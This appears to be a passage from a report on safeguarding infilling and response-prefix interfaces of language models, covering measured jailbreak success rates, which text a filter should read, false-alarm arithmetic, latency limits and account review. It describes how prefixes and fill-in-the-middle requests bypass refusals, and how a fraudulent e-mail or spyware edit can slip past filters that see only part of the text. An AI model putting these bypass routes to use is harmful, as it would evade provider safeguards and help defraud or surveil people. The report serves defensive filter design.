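The results most relevant to infilling come from the requests sent to DeepSeek without any attack. The model produced harmful output for 40.6% of them through the fill-in-the-middle interface and 1.7% through chat. On a second collection, XSTest, the figures were 53.5% and 0%. This is close to a matched test, although the two interfaces may have had different filters. The requests were questions and instructions, so the results don't measure how often the model would complete a half-written harmful document.

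The low figures need different interpretations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 officially accepted response prefixes, so its 3.5% is good evidence that a provider can offer the feature fairly safely. For GPT-5.2, Li and colleagues copied Claude's message structure, but OpenAI's interface may have treated the added words as a finished turn instead of an opening to continue. If so, the test provides little evidence about the model itself. Grok returned errors from a separate safety mechanism, so its result partly reflects a filter.

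Two large providers have been withdrawing these interfaces. OpenAI labelled its Completions API "legacy" in 2023 and said it did not plan to release new public models for it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the three models that had replaced the older completion models were due to shut down on 28 September 2026, and the completion versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 23 October. By November, OpenAI no longer listed any of these models among its upcoming shutdowns. It did not list the completions endpoint itself as deprecated, so the interface may outlast them.

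Anthropic deprecated its Text Completions API in favour of one built around messages. Version 1.0 of its Python library dropped the old interface in August 2026, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. The notes also state that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support response prefixes. Claude Haiku 5.5, released that October, can also reject them with an error. The notes give no reason for these changes, so safety may not have been the motive.

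Other providers still offer infilling. In October 2026, DeepSeek's *FIM Completion API (Beta)* covered two models newer than the one Li and colleagues tested. Mistral's *FIM* documented a dedicated endpoint in June, and in January Google Cloud's *Codestral 2* advertised a Mistral model built for infilling.

Response prefixes also remain available. SiliconFlow, a model-hosting service, documented them in July 2026. Huawei Cloud did so in August, seven months after Huawei researchers called the feature a significant security vulnerability. DeepSeek's documentation for a similar feature, *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, dates from November 2025, and Alibaba Cloud's for *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* dates from April 2025, so both features may have changed since.

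These features have ordinary uses. DeepSeek's example fixes the opening so that the answer starts as Python code, and stops the output before any explanation. But the same two settings remove the places where a chat model would normally refuse. Anthropic's structured outputs guarantee a format without letting the caller write the opening. Restricting the output can also suppress refusals, as Zhang, Lu and Li found with models limited to valid code. It is therefore useful that Anthropic's interface reports a refusal as a separate status, with a category and an explanation that an editor could show outside the document.

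A provider can also limit an interface without withdrawing it. It could drop response prefixes where structured outputs do the same job, and still offer infilling to code editors but cap the length of each completion. A cap would not stop someone from assembling a harmful text from many short completions, so a filter would need to check more than the latest completion.

### What a filter reads

A filter for infilling can check the text around the gap, the new text, or the whole passage after the two are joined. Which text it checks can determine whether it has any chance of detecting harm. In this version of the fake bank e-mail, for example, only the whole passage is clearly fraudulent.

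| What the filter reads | Text | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and suffix | "We have noticed unusual activity on your account. To keep it open, (gap) before 6 p.m. today." | A real notice that asks the customer to phone the bank |
| New text alone | "enter your password at the address below" | Instructions on a login page |
| Document after the edit | The complete message | An example in a lesson on recognising fraud |

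A filter on the prefix and suffix can run before the model writes anything, and it works well when the surrounding text is openly harmful. When that text is a bank's notice about unusual activity, the filter would have to guess what the model will write. If it blocked every such notice, it would also stop the bank's own staff from writing them.

If a filter checks only the new text, the user's own words can't trigger it. The model could still complete a sentence about the weather in a crime writer's violent chapter. But this filter cannot detect harm that depends on context, and it has nothing to check when an edit only deletes text. For example, a remote-support program might ask the computer's owner for permission before it records the screen. Deleting the line that requests permission would turn the program into spyware.

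The finished document shows the result of either edit, but not who wrote which part. A filter that reads only the finished document would block a corrected copy of a hateful leaflet, even if the model had changed just a few commas for a moderator. To judge what the edit added, the filter can score the document twice:

added harm ≈ score after the edit − score before it

The scores below are invented and run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

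| Edit | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the gap in the bank message | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Correcting commas in a hateful leaflet | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Correcting the quantity in a poison recipe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

The difference in scores separates the first two cases correctly but fails on the third, because the recipe's score was already near the maximum and could not rise when the edit made the recipe work. For dangerous instructions, the filter needs to read both versions and judge what changed, which requires a more capable model than one that scores a single text.

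Filters can miss a harmful passage diluted by ordinary text, so scoring a whole file is risky. Scoring only a window around the edit avoids this, but the window must be wide enough to include the lines that give the new text its meaning. Coding agents may spread a program over several files, so a window in one of them can be too narrow. Kumar and Maple recommend inspecting the files an agent writes as well as its chat replies.

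### What vendors say their filters do

GitHub has described several filters around Copilot. One blocks offensive language in prompts and avoids suggestions in sensitive contexts. Another, announced in February 2023, looks for insecure patterns in suggested code, such as passwords written directly into a program and database queries that an attacker could alter. A third, which users can turn on, compares a suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if they match.

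The second and third filters address accidental bugs and copying, so well-written, original ransomware could pass both. The third is still a useful precedent because it checks the suggestion together with the surrounding code and is fast enough for autocomplete. The first comes closest to a filter for harmful aims, but it evidently stopped few of the attempts when Cheng and colleagues attacked a 2024 version of Copilot.

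DeepSeek documents a filter on its infilling interface but doesn't say which categories of content it covers. When the filter removes content, the response lists "content_filter" as the reason the output stopped. The reason is "stop" when a completion ends normally. An editor can therefore distinguish a blocked completion from an empty one and notify the user. The 93.5% attack success rate on DeepSeek V3.2 suggests that whatever filter ran on this interface at the time caught little.

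Customers can add their own filters. Anthropic's inference hooks, introduced in August 2026 for business customers, hold each prompt until the customer's security server allows or denies it. They cover the Claude chat apps and the Claude Code agent, and record every denial. Because this check happens before the model writes, such hooks can detect a harmful request or draft in the prompt, but not harm that appears only in the model's text.

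### Why most blocks would be mistakes

If harmful completions are rare, most of a filter's blocks would be mistakes, as would most of a model's own refusals. Suppose a tool produces a million completions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its filter blocks 90% of the harmful completions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. The filter would then block 9 harmful completions and about 1,000 harmless ones each day.

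harmful completions blocked = 10 × 0.9 = 9

harmless completions blocked = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the blocks are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one in 110,000.

The filter's error rate can be acceptable for withholding suggestions, because the tool still delivers 99.9% of its harmless completions. But the same rate can be far too high for banning users. If the provider closed accounts on the same evidence, it would punish up to 1,000 innocent people to stop at most 9 others.

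A second, slower check on the flagged completions would reduce false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the harmful ones and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, about 8 harmful and 10 harmless completions would remain blocked. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes. If both react to words such as "exploit", the second will clear far fewer of the first one's false alarms.

False alarm rates also differ between subjects. In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for requests that it refuses before producing any output, but only in three categories where it measures few false positives. These include biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests that false alarms are more common in cybersecurity. Filters on coding tools have the same problem because attackers and defenders write similar code.

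### Filtering within half a second

The model and any filter on autocomplete must together finish within the half-second limit. Suppose the model takes 350 milliseconds and a small filter takes 100. A filter on the prefix and suffix can run alongside the model and add no delay. A filter on the joined text has to wait for the completion, which brings the total to 450 milliseconds. Running a second 100-millisecond filter after that would bring the total to 550 and exceed the limit.

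Fast filters can also be inconsistent. Li and colleagues had Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model trained to judge safety, repeatedly label the reasoning behind a refusal to explain how to spread fake news. It labeled the reasoning safe in about 80% of runs, controversial in about 10% and unsafe in about 10%. To reduce such errors, they ran the model nine times and took the majority label. This takes nine times the computation, but if the runs were independent, at most about 2% of these majority labels would be wrong.

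They also found that general-purpose models judged more accurately and consistently when they gave a brief reason before the label. Giving a reason made each judgement slower and more expensive. The tradeoff could be worthwhile in chat-based editing, where users already wait several seconds. In autocomplete, a provider could reserve the slower check for the few completions that a fast filter flags, and withhold those until the check finishes. With the figures in the base-rate example, only about one completion in a thousand would be delayed.

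### Blocking, logging and later review

Checks that run after the completion have more time and more text to work with, but they can't prevent the user from receiving it.

| Measure | When it acts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Before the user sees the text | It can prevent the harm | It must decide quickly and from little context |
| Logging | After each request | It preserves evidence of patterns | It stores private text and stops nothing by itself |
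| Account review | After several flags | It can stop repeated misuse | It misses people who misuse the tool once |
| Checking finished files | When someone saves, shares or runs a file | It can read the whole document | The user may already have copied the text |

Logging is a particular problem for autocomplete because the tool may send part of the user's file, including company secrets and private letters, after every pause in typing. A provider can limit the intrusion by keeping only flagged requests or deleting everything after a fixed period. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 unless it expressly authorises use without retention. Keeping records for that long would let a reviewer connect requests made on different days.

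Reviewing accounts instead of individual completions makes better use of weak evidence. Suppose 100,000 people share the million completions equally, and false alarms fall on them at random. Only about 5 innocent users would get two or more false alarms in a day. If one other person made all 10 harmful requests, that person would almost certainly get at least two flags. A reviewer who looked only at accounts with two or more flags could then examine about 6 accounts instead of 1,009 completions. If ten people had made one harmful request each, this rule would miss nearly all of them.

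Some users, such as crime writers and security researchers, could trigger false alarms every day, so repeated flags should lead to human review rather than an automatic ban. The reviewer also needs to know which user made each request, because many editing tools send all their users' requests through one company account, and banning that account would cut off every user. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let such a company identify the customer behind each request, so that a restriction can apply to that customer alone.

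Checks on finished files suit harms that take time to cause. A company can scan a program before it runs or an e-mail campaign before it goes out, when it can read all the pieces together. It can also review how an agent produced the files. Since August 2026, for example, Anthropic has let business customers retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions on their employees' machines. These checks work when the company controls the files and wants to prevent the harm, but they do little against someone who works alone and copies the text elsewhere.

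The best combination of safeguards depends on how the text would cause harm. Instructions that could help kill many people may be dangerous as soon as someone reads them, so a provider should block on fairly weak evidence and accept more false alarms. Spyware and fraudulent e-mail campaigns need further work before they harm anyone, so the provider can let doubtful completions through and rely more on account review and checks of the finished files.
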